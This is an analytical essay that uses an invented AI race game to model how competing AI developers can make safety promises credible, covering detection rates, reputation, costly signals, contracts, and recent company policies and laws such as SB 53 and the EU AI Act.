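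Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studies a leader that knows something about itself that the follower does not. This private information affects the leader's choice but does not directly affect the follower's payoff. It restores the leader's advantage, even in pure strategies. If the noise in what the follower observes is small, every equilibrium is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except perhaps for a range of leaders that all behave alike and so reveal nothing about themselves.

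The unequal race game can show how the follower's doubt about the leader helps. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 90% chance that the leader's risk of a setback is 0.4 and a 10% chance that it is only 0.1. A leader with a risk of 0.1 would rather race than have both developers be careful, so it will be Unsafe whatever it has promised. If reports about the leader are wrong 10% of the time, a report of Unsafe work is as likely to be true as false. The follower needs to be 68% confident that the leader is Safe to stay Safe itself, so it switches to Unsafe after such a report. Knowing this, a leader with a risk of 0.4 expects 53.6 points from keeping its promise and 44.0 from breaking it, so it keeps the promise.

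If the follower thought the leader had only a 1% chance of being reckless, it would still be about 92% confident after a bad report that the leader was not reckless, and would ignore the report. The leader with a risk of 0.4 would then be tempted to cheat. A developer that wants to make its promise credible may therefore benefit from rivals that are somewhat suspicious of it.

Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, rejects the follower's reasoning more directly. Suppose an employer expects a certain level of effort from a worker, and that this effort has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a lower result. If the employer sees the lower result, the standard theory requires it to keep believing that the worker made the expected effort. Kim finds it more reasonable to conclude that the worker did something else, and proposes that players should be free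 to abandon their expectations when they see something sufficiently unlikely. This rule restores the leader's advantage. The proposal has some experimental support, since people often depart from the laws of probability after rare events. It helps less when reports are wrong 10% of the time, because a false alarm is then not very surprising.

### False alarms and missed breaches

In Bagwell's game, a message can report a breach that never happened or fail to report one that did. The argument depends on the first kind of error. The follower dismisses a warning because it could have appeared even if the leader had kept its word.

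Bagwell's general result therefore requires that the follower could receive the same messages whatever the leader does. That condition fails if the follower can obtain evidence that appears only when the leader has broken its commitment. Even a follower that was completely sure of the leader would have to change its mind on seeing it. For example, if a developer promises to withhold a model and then puts it on sale, nobody can dismiss the sale as a faulty report. Evidence that a developer's testing was too lax is easier to dispute.

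The follower does not have to catch every breach if the evidence it does get is conclusive. In an example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the follower either sees the leader's action perfectly or sees nothing. The leader's commitment survives in a pure-strategy equilibrium if the chance of seeing the action is at least 75%. In Bagwell's example, a 50% chance would be enough.

The same calculation works for the unequal race game. If the leader keeps its promise, it gets 59. If it breaks the promise, it gets 72.96 when the follower misses the breach and 40.8 when the follower detects it and chooses Unsafe. With a detection rate d, the leader keeps its promise if

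59 ≥ 72.96(1 − d) + 40.8d.

This requires d to be at least (72.96 − 59)/(72.96 − 40.8), or about 43%. The percentage is a new calculation from the game's invented payoffs and does not come from the economic literature. It assumes that the evidence arrives before the follower chooses.

So in pure strategies, a source that catches 44% of breaches and never raises a false alarm can sustain the leader's promise, but one that catches 99% and raises a false alarm 1% of the time cannot. The difference is smaller when the leader can cheat occasionally, as in the equilibrium van Damme and Hurkens favour. The next table extends that equilibrium to the unequal race game. Each row gives the lowest detection rate that works and the outcome at that rate.

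| False alarm rate | Detection rate needed | How often the leader cheats | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | Never | 59 |
| 5% | 52% | 4.4% | 56.3 |
| 10% | 60% | 7.3% | 53.6 |
| 20% | 77% | 11.0% | 48.3 |

Each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by about 1.7 percentage points, because a careful leader loses 53.6 in payoff when the follower wrongly turns against it, while a leader that has cheated loses only 32.16 when the follower finds out. At a false alarm rate of about 34%, even perfect detection would give the leader no more than the 40.8 it gets without a commitment.

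A follower could avoid the need for occasional cheating by binding itself to act on every warning, including those it thinks are false. With a 1% false alarm rate, it would lose only about 0.1 points on average if the leader kept its promise. But the follower would then need its own commitment power, because when a warning came it would prefer to trust the leader and stay Safe.

### When the leader would keep its promise anyway

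Noise does no such harm when the leader has no temptation to cheat. If both developers have a 0.6 risk of a setback, the leader does best to play Safe when the follower plays Safe, even if the follower would dismiss every bad report. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved a more general result for games with several leaders and followers. If an outcome is an equilibrium when everyone moves at once, and the leaders do not randomise, it is still an equilibrium when the leaders move first and the followers observe their moves imperfectly.

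This preserves bad outcomes as well as good ones. At a risk of 0.6, the simultaneous game also has an equilibrium in which both developers are Unsafe. If the follower could see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader could rule out this equilibrium by being Safe. If the follower's view is noisy and it is convinced the leader is Unsafe, it will treat a report that the leader is Safe as an error and remain Unsafe. A leader that chose Safe would then get a payoff of 5.4.

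A distrustful follower needs evidence that could appear only if the leader had kept its promise. A system that gives conclusive evidence of breaches is not enough, because a follower that hears of no breach will assume that it missed one. In the race game where both risks are 0.6, a Safe leader should be willing to go first if it has at least a 41% chance of producing proof that it kept its promise, since its expected payoff would then exceed the 27.2 it gets when both are Unsafe. In the unequal game, it would need a 66% chance, because it gives up 40.8 by being Safe. A leader may therefore have to prove its good conduct to win a rival's trust, while a rival that already trusts it needs a way to detect a breach.

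### Two developers watching each other

At a risk of 0.3 for both developers, a follower would exploit a leader that stayed Safe unconditionally. The two could instead agree that each will stay Safe until it receives conclusive evidence that the other has broken the agreement, and will then switch to Unsafe. Each then faces the same choice as a follower whose leader has promised to match it, so neither gains by cheating if the detection rate is at least (85.12 − 59)/(85.12 − 47.6), or about 70%.

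Each developer now has to be able to detect the other's breaches. The threat to switch still needs no enforcement. But if false alarms are possible, two developers that trust each other completely will dismiss reports of a breach, and the threat will no longer deter breaches.

The required detection rate falls quickly as the private risk of careless work rises. Like the 70%, these figures are new calculations from the race game.

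| Risk of a setback for both developers | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 7% |

A company needs little supervision if it expects to suffer badly from its own carelessness, and the most if it expects to escape the consequences. In AI, the carelessness of a company that expects to escape them may still be dangerous to everyone else.

All these rates assume that the other developer can switch in time, which in this game means before the cheat has gained half a step. As with a promise to match, a delay of one round removes almost all of the deterrent. At a risk of 0.3, a 70% chance of immediate discovery deters a breach that certain discovery one round later would not.

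## Can a promise that nobody can check still play the leader's part?

Suppose a rival can read a developer's promise but cannot check, before making its own choice, whether the developer is keeping it. The detection rates in the race game imply that the rival should ignore the promise if the developer would gain by cheating. Economists and political scientists have looked for ways a leader in this position could still be believed. It might simply talk, rely on its record in earlier races, make a sacrifice to prove its sincerity, or sign a contract with a third party.

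### Words alone

Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives two tests for an announced plan. The announcement is self-committing if the speaker, expecting the listener to believe it, wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends care only about eating together and one names a restaurant, her announcement passes both tests, and the other can rely on it without proof.

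When both developers have a 0.3 risk of a setback, a promise to be Safe fails both tests. If the rival chose Safe, the developer would gain 26.1 points by breaking its promise, and it would want the rival to choose Safe whatever it planned to do itself. A rival that believed the promise would also exploit it. In the unequal game, a follower that believed the leader's promise would choose Safe, but the leader would then gain 13.96 points by breaking it, so the follower has no reason to trust the leader. The firms in Qi's model ignore costless announcements because they face a similar temptation.

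Farrell and Rabin note that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often act as if they prefer to cooperate with someone who cooperates. For talk between two developers to work at p = 0.3, each would have to value mutual caution at least 26.1 points more than the payoffs show, and know that the other does too.

At p = 0.6, the promise is self-committing, because a leader whose rival is Safe does best to be Safe too. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this is not enough. In his version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, that hunter gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A hunter who intends to catch rabbits still wants the other to go after the stag. He would therefore say "I will hunt the stag" whatever he planned to do, and the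 other hunter learns nothing from hearing it. In the race game, a developer that plans to be Unsafe has the same reason to promise to be Safe.

However, a developer that has convinced its rival has no reason to be Unsafe at this level of risk. It would race only if it doubted that its rival was convinced. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's objection but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. The race game also requires less confidence in the other player than Aumann's example, in which a hunter should go after the stag only if at least 87.5% sure that the other hunter will too. At p = 0.6, a developer needs to be only 68% sure that its rival will be Safe.

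Experiments have supported both sides. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found strong coordination when the sender chose a message before choosing an action. The experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* supported Aumann, because agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred that the other make a particular choice, as developers in the race game always do. Charness's result suggests that a developer will be more believable if it announces its policy before settling its plans, since a company that has already decided to race still has an incentive to promise caution.

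A developer might instead try to persuade its rival by talking about the danger. Suppose both face the same risk but only one knows its size. That developer would like its rival to believe the risk is 0.6, because the rival would then be willing to match a Safe leader. If the risk were really 0.3, the developer could exploit that belief to get 85.12 instead of 47.6. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar problem in hiring, where every applicant wants the demanding job and claims high ability to get it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. A developer has to show its evidence to change a rival's estimate of the risk.

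Talk can therefore replace verification when both developers' risks are between 0.515 and 0.921, where the problem is coordination. If the leader would rather break its promise, verification is still needed.

### A reputation for caution

A developer that expects to race many times has another reason to keep its word. Suppose a leader with a risk of 0.4 meets a long series of followers with a risk of 0.6. Each follower races once and knows how the leader behaved in every earlier race. The followers think the leader is probably an opportunist but has a small chance of being a committed type, which chooses Safe in every race regardless of the payoffs.

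Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that this small chance is enough to help a patient opportunist. In every Nash equilibrium, the opportunist's average payoff has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the opportunist becomes more patient. Manea's *Reputation* defines the Stackelberg payoff as the leader's payoff in the weak version of the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the leader limited to a single action. In the unequal race game, it is the 59 points the leader gets by committing to Safe.

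The proof relies on what happens if the opportunist imitates the committed type. A follower is Unsafe only if it thinks the chance of a Safe leader is at most 68%. If the leader then turns out to have been Safe, the next follower uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the chance that the leader is the committed type. The rule divides the old estimate by the probability of a Safe leader, which was at most 0.68, so the estimate rises by a factor of at least 1.47. This can happen only a limited number of times, because once the estimate exceeds 68%, every follower is Safe.

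The table applies this argument to the unequal race game. The last column compares the points the leader loses while the followers doubt it with the 18.2 points it gains in each later race, weighting early and late points equally.

| Initial chance of a committed type | Most races in which followers can be Unsafe | Later races needed to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
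| 1% | 11 | 22 |

Patience matters because the losses may come first. With an initial chance of 1%, a leader that values each race at 99% of the one before is guaranteed an average of about 53.4 points. If it values each race at only 90% of the one before, the guarantee drops to 22.2, which is less than the 40.8 it can get by always being Unsafe.

A safety policy calls for different actions in different circumstances, so a reputation for keeping promises may suit a developer better than a reputation for one fixed action. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a patient seller that announces what it will do in each period, and buyers who know only whether it has kept its word before. The seller can secure nearly its Stackelberg payoff if buyers are slightly unsure which actions are available to it. It may do much worse if they know that every action is always available.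 Buyers may then take a promise of high quality as a sign of fraud, in which case honest sellers stop making the promise and buyers never see it kept. Honest developers could likewise stop making ambitious safety promises if rivals dismissed them all as public relations.

In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a seller can also cheat and then easily erase the evidence. A patient, opportunistic seller still builds a reputation, because buyers judge it by the length of its record, and erasing a bad period makes the record shorter. This is encouraging for rivals that depend on a developer's reports about itself, provided they know how many reports there should be.

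All these results still require followers to learn something about the leader's past conduct. Reputation allows that conduct to be checked after a race, which may be much easier than checking it during one.

Some promises produce no record until it is too late. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) discusses a firm that chooses how hard to work only after a customer has decided to buy. If nobody buys, an honest firm cannot show that it would have worked hard, and its reputation may never improve. Similarly, if a developer promises to withhold any model above some threshold of danger, rivals cannot tell whether it would keep the promise until it has such a model. A record of publishing reports on time shows only that the developer keeps its word when doing so requires little sacrifice.

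If rivals observe past conduct imperfectly, a reputation takes longer to build and does not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that under fairly general conditions, followers eventually become almost certain that an opportunistic leader is opportunistic. A leader that everyone trusts can cheat occasionally while followers blame the bad reports on noise, but over many periods there are more bad reports than noise would explain. The leader may still do well on average, because it values the early periods most. People who depend on its caution in later periods have less protection, and Mailath and Samuelson point out that an outside observer may not know how old the relationship is.

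### When the rival is also there to stay

Competing AI developers expect to meet again, unlike the followers in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem. This weakens the result, because a long-lived follower also cares how the leader will react to its choice. The follower may be sure that the leader will be Safe as things stand, but fear that slowing down would provoke a damaging response. If that response never occurs in equilibrium, the follower never learns that its fear is mistaken.

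Mailath and Samuelson describe two results for leaders that are much more patient than their followers. In one, Klaus Schmidt showed that such a leader can still secure close to its Stackelberg payoff if its preferred commitment holds the follower to the lowest payoff that a hostile leader could force on it. The race game meets this condition at p = 0.3, but the best single action for the leader to commit to is Unsafe. A reputation for playing Unsafe earns the leader 47.6, which it would get without the reputation.

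In the unequal game, a Safe leader makes the follower much better off than a hostile one would, so Schmidt's result does not apply. Martin Cripps, Schmidt and Jonathan Thomas proved a weaker guarantee for such games. They assume that the follower may choose any response that gives it at least 27.2, the payoff it could secure against a hostile leader. The follower gets 48.64 by being Unsafe against a Safe leader, so it may choose Unsafe, and the leader is guaranteed only 5.4.

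Two long-lived developers can instead support caution with a threat. At p = 0.3, suppose both are Safe until one turns out to have been Unsafe, after which both are Unsafe in every race. A developer that cheats gains 26.1 points once, then loses 11.4 points in each later race because the other stops cooperating. The threat deters cheating if each developer expects at least 2.3 more races on average and values them as much as the present one.

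If some breaches go undetected, the developers need to expect more races. If they expect nine more, a chance of detection just over 25% is enough, provided there are no false alarms. Within a single race, each developer needed a 70% chance of catching the other immediately. A long relationship therefore considerably reduces the need for verification.

But the relationship has to continue. If both developers know which race will be the last, they will be Unsafe in it, so they have no reason to be Safe in the one before, and so on back to the first. In a long series, a small chance that one of them sincerely returns cooperation can delay this collapse, but it doesn't give an opportunist a reason to be Safe in the last race.

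A single race with unusually high stakes can be just as damaging. If the payoffs in this race are ten times as large as usual, the developer needs to expect about 23 ordinary races afterwards instead of 2.3. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studied games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. In such games, reputation can be useless even to a very patient player whose actions everyone sees, because caution today may never be rewarded. Luo also found conditions that restore its value, including that the game must be likely enough to continue to make the commitment worth keeping.

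Developers release models often enough to build reputations for how they handle ordinary releases. But if the winner of a race to automate AI research expected to stay ahead permanently, it would have little further use for its rivals' trust. Reputation would therefore be least reliable as a reason to believe promises about the models that cause the most concern.

A developer also has a reputation with people other than its rivals. Fudenberg and colleagues mention the investment bank First Boston, which lost many senior staff to Merrill Lynch in the early 1990s after an executive broke a promise about bonuses. Employees can see breaches that competitors cannot, so if they cared about a safety promise, the risk of losing them might make it somewhat more credible. Rivals would still have to judge how many employees would leave and whether the loss would outweigh the prize for winning.

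### Paying to be believed

If a developer's word alone doesn't convince a rival, the developer could back it by accepting a loss or the risk of one. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for national leaders to do this. They can sink costs, by paying for something regardless of what happens next, or tie their hands, by exposing themselves to a penalty they suffer only if they back down. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes the first as a form of signalling and the second as a form of commitment, and notes that earlier research had often confused the two.

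Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
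| Installment | Later | No | Keeping account of the chips in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | Public commitments to test models |
| Reducible | Now, with a chance to recover the money | Yes | Investments in more interpretable models |

CSET defines costly signals as those for which the sender loses something if it backs down, but the first two kinds don't fit that definition. If a leader in the unequal race game spends 30 points in advance, its payoff from keeping the promise falls from 59 to 29, and its payoff from breaking it falls from 72.96 to 42.96. The leader still gains 13.96 by breaking the promise, so a sunk cost can influence the follower only through what it reveals about the leader.

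How much a follower can learn from a leader's sacrifice depends on which other kinds of leader would make the same one. The next table compares four possible leaders facing a follower with a risk of 0.6. One leader cares about the public and counts its own Unsafe work as a loss of 20 points. The follower chooses Safe if it trusts the leader and Unsafe if it doesn't, and the leader then responds in its own interest.

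| Leader | Payoff if distrusted | Payoff if trusted | Most it would pay for trust | Keeps its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, risk of 0.6 | 27.2 | 59 | 31.8 | Yes |
| Cares about the public, risk of 0.4 | 20.8 | 59 | 38.2 | Yes |
| Selfish, risk of 0.4 | 40.8 | 72.96 | 32.2 | No |
| Selfish, risk of 0.3 | 47.6 | 85.12 | 37.5 | No |

If the follower worries only about the selfish leader with a risk of 0.4, the leader that cares about the public can prove itself by giving up 33 points, which the selfish one would not do. The leader that cares about the public ends up with 26 points, a little more than the 20.8 it would get without the follower's trust. If the follower also worries about the selfish leader with a risk of 0.3, proving itself means giving up at least 37.5 points, which uses up almost all of the gain from being trusted. The first leader in the table cannot prove itself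 this way, because both leaders that would cheat are willing to give up more points than it is.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about governments. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it could go on to dominate the others, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. By contrast, an opportunistic developer can still race if nobody trusts it, which limits how much it will give up to be trusted.

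Even a convincing signal shows only what the sender is like now. Patell and Guest describe a type shift problem, in which new people take over or the same people change their aims. A company may face this problem when it replaces its chief executive. They also describe a power shift problem, in which the gains from breaking the promise grow after the sender has made it. If the prize for winning the race rose from 100 to 1,000 points, the leader's gain from breaking its promise would rise from 13.96 to about 104. The leader that counts its own carelessness as a loss of 20 points would then break the promise too, even if its signal had been honest.

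A missing signal is also hard to interpret. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices while competing. A rival that spends nothing on reassurance might be careless or just short of money.

Tied hands change the payoffs directly. In the unequal game, a penalty of about 14 points is enough to make the leader keep its promise, but only if every breach comes to light. If only one breach in ten does, the penalty has to be about 140 points, more than the 121.6 that a winner can earn. If the company can lose no more than everything it has won, at least 19% of breaches must come to light. This is less than half of the 43% required when the follower's reaction is the only deterrent, and discovery can come after the race.

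The breach must also upset someone who can punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if they benefited from the breach. A developer's customers might also forgive a broken promise to a competitor if it got them a better product sooner.

With a reducible cost, the developer could pay a deposit and get it back only if it kept its promise. In experiments, Quek found that all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. For a deposit to give the developer a reason to keep its promise, someone has to decide whether to return it. In CSET's example of investment in interpretable models, the return doesn't depend on keeping the promise, because the models could be just as useful to a developer that broke it.

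Some acts combine these effects. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) observed that mobilising an army costs money immediately and also makes the country more likely to win a war. He found that bluffing can occur in equilibrium when an act does both, unlike in models where it does only one. Safety work that a developer pays for in advance is somewhat similar, because it also reduces what the developer would save by cheating. In the race game, however, this reduction is too small to keep the leader Safe.

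### Contracts that rivals cannot see

A developer could try to bind itself through a private contract with an insurer, an investor or its own managers. By 1991, economists had shown that a company can gain by giving the people who act for it incentives that differ from its own, as long as its competitors can see the contract. That year, Michael Katz published a paper on what happens when competitors can't see it.

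In the unequal race game, a secret contract that forces the leader to be Safe has the same weakness as any other commitment the follower cannot see. If the follower expected the contract and chose Safe, the leader would do better not to sign. The follower can work this out, so it chooses Unsafe even if the leader has signed.

Katz found that hidden contracts can still have commitment value when they also solve a problem between the parties who sign them. Suppose the leader needs liability insurance, and the insurer will cover it only if it is Safe. If the insurance is worth more than 13.96 points to the leader, it will sign when it expects the follower to be Safe. Both developers being Safe is then an equilibrium, although both being Unsafe remains one. If the insurance is worth more than 35.4 points, which is what the leader gives up by being Safe against an Unsafe follower, the leader will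 sign whatever it expects the follower to do. A follower that knows how much the leader needs the insurance can then infer that the contract exists without seeing it.

A public contract is no better than a promise nobody can check if the parties can secretly cancel it. Schelling saw the same problem with the house buyer's bet. Once the follower has chosen Safe, the leader would offer the third party up to 13.96 points to release it, and a follower that expects the third party to accept will ignore the contract.

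An insurer that would have to pay for the consequences of careless work is harder to buy off. If it expects the leader's carelessness to cost it more than 13.96 points in claims, no payment would be acceptable to both sides. The insurer also has its own reasons to inspect the developer, and the developer may show an insurer things it would never show a competitor. The rival then needs evidence only that the policy is in force and that the insurer would lose by ignoring a breach.

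## What could stop a developer from changing its policy later?

A follower that slows down because it trusts a leader's promise is vulnerable until it can speed up again, so the promise has to last at least that long. Suppose the leader in the unequal race game withdraws its promise at the start of the race. If the follower hears about the withdrawal in time to be Unsafe from the first round, the leader gets 40.8 instead of the 59 it would get by keeping its promise, so it has no reason to withdraw. If the follower hears one round late, the leader gains half a step, keeps it, and expects (100 + 2.4 + 8 × 2) × 0.6, or about 71.

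The leader could therefore give notice of any policy change instead of promising never to make one, as long as the notice is longer than the follower's reaction time. This covers only changes that the leader makes openly.

### Changing a company's own rules

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two people who propose changes also normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. The Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, but it has no veto over the policy.

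Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. A rival can therefore learn of a change by the time it applies, but may get no advance warning. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Days since the previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | 286 | Complete rewrite, which dropped the earlier pledge to pause |
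| 3.1 | 2 April | 37 | Adjusted the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when its promises about competitors don't apply |
| 3.2 | 29 April | 27 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | 27 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | 43 | Adjusted the threshold for automated AI research again; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a risk report; let fewer employees see the full reports |

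Most of the changes after version 3.0 were small, and some made the policy stricter. But version 3.4 clarified the threshold for automated AI research, which also defines the "highly capable" models covered by Anthropic's main promises about competitors. Under the clarification, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely keep overall progress from slowing down. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI and had been hard to define. That is plausible, but a rival relying on those promises has to watch for changes to the definitions too.

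Anthropic also says it will try not to make its safety roadmap, a published list of planned improvements, less ambitious just because it can't meet the goals. Developers will be tempted to lower goals that are hard to meet, so this is a useful commitment, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether a goal was unachievable or just inconvenient.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership decides on proposed changes through the same process it uses for decisions about safeguards. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. None of the three companies needs the consent of a rival or a regulator to change its policy.

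Kydland and Prescott suggested making economic policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for example by having new rules take effect only after two years. The delay removes much of the temptation to change a rule for short-term gain, because people can adjust before the new rule applies. A developer could adopt a shorter delay for any change that weakens its safeguards. However, a board that can amend the policy can also abolish the delay, unless someone outside the company has to agree.

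### What the law holds a developer to

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's published policy partly binding. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. The law lists topics the framework must address, such as thresholds and safeguards, but lets each company decide how strict to be.

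A developer that wants to be less careful can rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, so a rival might not learn of the change until a month later. Anthropic's own rule is stricter on timing. The law mainly penalises a developer that secretly departs from its framework without changing the text, and it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

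The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the unequal race game, where the prize is 100 points, the leader gains 13.96 points by breaking its promise. If the other payoffs scale with the prize, a single $1 million penalty deters a breach only when the prize is worth less than about $7.2 million, even if every breach is detected. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the prize for leading in AI is likely to be far larger.

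New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a financial news site, it also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set a fixed standard by banning the deployment of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

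Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits should make secret breaches easier to find, and fines deter more when more breaches are found. Audits do less to stop a developer from openly lowering its own standard.

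The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a fixed standard. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks to the public across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. A company can't escape these duties by editing its policy. But the duties are broad, and each company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice writes its own framework for meeting them. It must send any updates to that framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

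The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the same calculation as before, a fine of 3% would deter the leader if the prize were worth less than about 21% of its annual turnover. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which might deter a developer more than the fine because it takes away part of the prize.

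The developer cannot repeal these laws by itself, though it can lobby for changes. Congress could also replace the state laws with a weaker federal one. A follower can usually learn of such a change in advance, because passing a law takes longer than changing a company policy.

### A pledge at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

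The Accord gave no dates for these steps. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A staff team that watches over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| A public plan, with a timetable, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
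| Minimum standards for the controls, set by the company itself | End of January 2027 |
| If possible, a compliance review by independent directors | End of January 2027 |

Rivals can easily check whether a company has kept some of these promises, such as announcing a plan. But Stan noted that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are also internal, so two companies could both meet the deadline with very different levels of caution. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for the board meeting.

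The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Under the text quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

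A company that broke the pledge might still anger a government whose contracts and export licences it wants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, might also treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it misled customers. Both penalties depend on officials who may have other priorities or leave office. Rivals would therefore have trouble estimating how severely a breach would be punished, yet in the unequal race game, the follower must be at least 68% confident that the leader will keep its word.

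The Accord did spare any company from having to go first, because all six signed together. It may also lead to something firmer, since its text acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators based inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and set the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures in these areas as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. Such a law would bind the rival as well as the leader, so its success would depend on enforcement rather than on whether the rival chose to follow.

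### Deposits, damages and liability

Private arrangements, such as a deposit that a developer forfeits if it breaks its promise, can impose larger penalties than state law. Their strength depends partly on who can release the developer from them. Schelling's house buyer could pay the third party to cancel the bet, and a bank holding a developer's deposit would have the same reason to cooperate. The rival would be harder to persuade. If the leader breaks its promise after the follower has chosen Safe, the follower loses 53.6 points and the leader gains only 13.96, so the leader could not profitably offer enough to buy the follower's consent. A deposit is therefore most dependable if it goes to the rival after a breach and only the rival can waive it. The rival would then be tempted to report false breaches, so a neutral party would have to judge its claims.

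The two companies could instead sign a contract under which the leader compensates the follower for its loss. US courts generally refuse to enforce penalties far larger than the loss they are meant to cover, but the contract would not need such a penalty in the race game, because the follower's loss is nearly four times the leader's gain. Full compensation would deter the leader if at least 26% of breaches were discovered, or 43% if a leader that has suffered a setback has no money left to pay. A deposit avoids this problem because the leader has already paid it.

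Liability for harm to the public can lead developers to choose Safe without any promise. Suppose both developers have a 0.3 risk of a setback, and each expects careless work to cost it a further 27 points in claims from people it harms. Each would then choose Safe if its rival did, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the expected claims exceeded about 42 points, each would choose Safe whatever its rival did. A developer cannot cancel this liability by changing its policy, and its rival faces the same rule.

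Liability deters a company least when the possible harm is greatest, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Victims also have to prove what caused the harm, which may be hard if several companies' models were involved. If a company breaks its own safety policy, victims may be able to use the policy as evidence of negligence. This strengthens existing promises but gives companies a reason to keep future ones vague.

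### The trouble with promises between competitors

A contract with a rival may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This does not cover a developer that slows down on its own, but two developers that promise each other to slow down can look like manufacturers agreeing to produce less. Courts do not enforce illegal agreements, so a developer that relied on a compensation contract with a rival might be unable to enforce it.

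Good intentions do not fully protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. An agreement between AI developers on a testing standard would be easier to defend than one on how fast to release new models.

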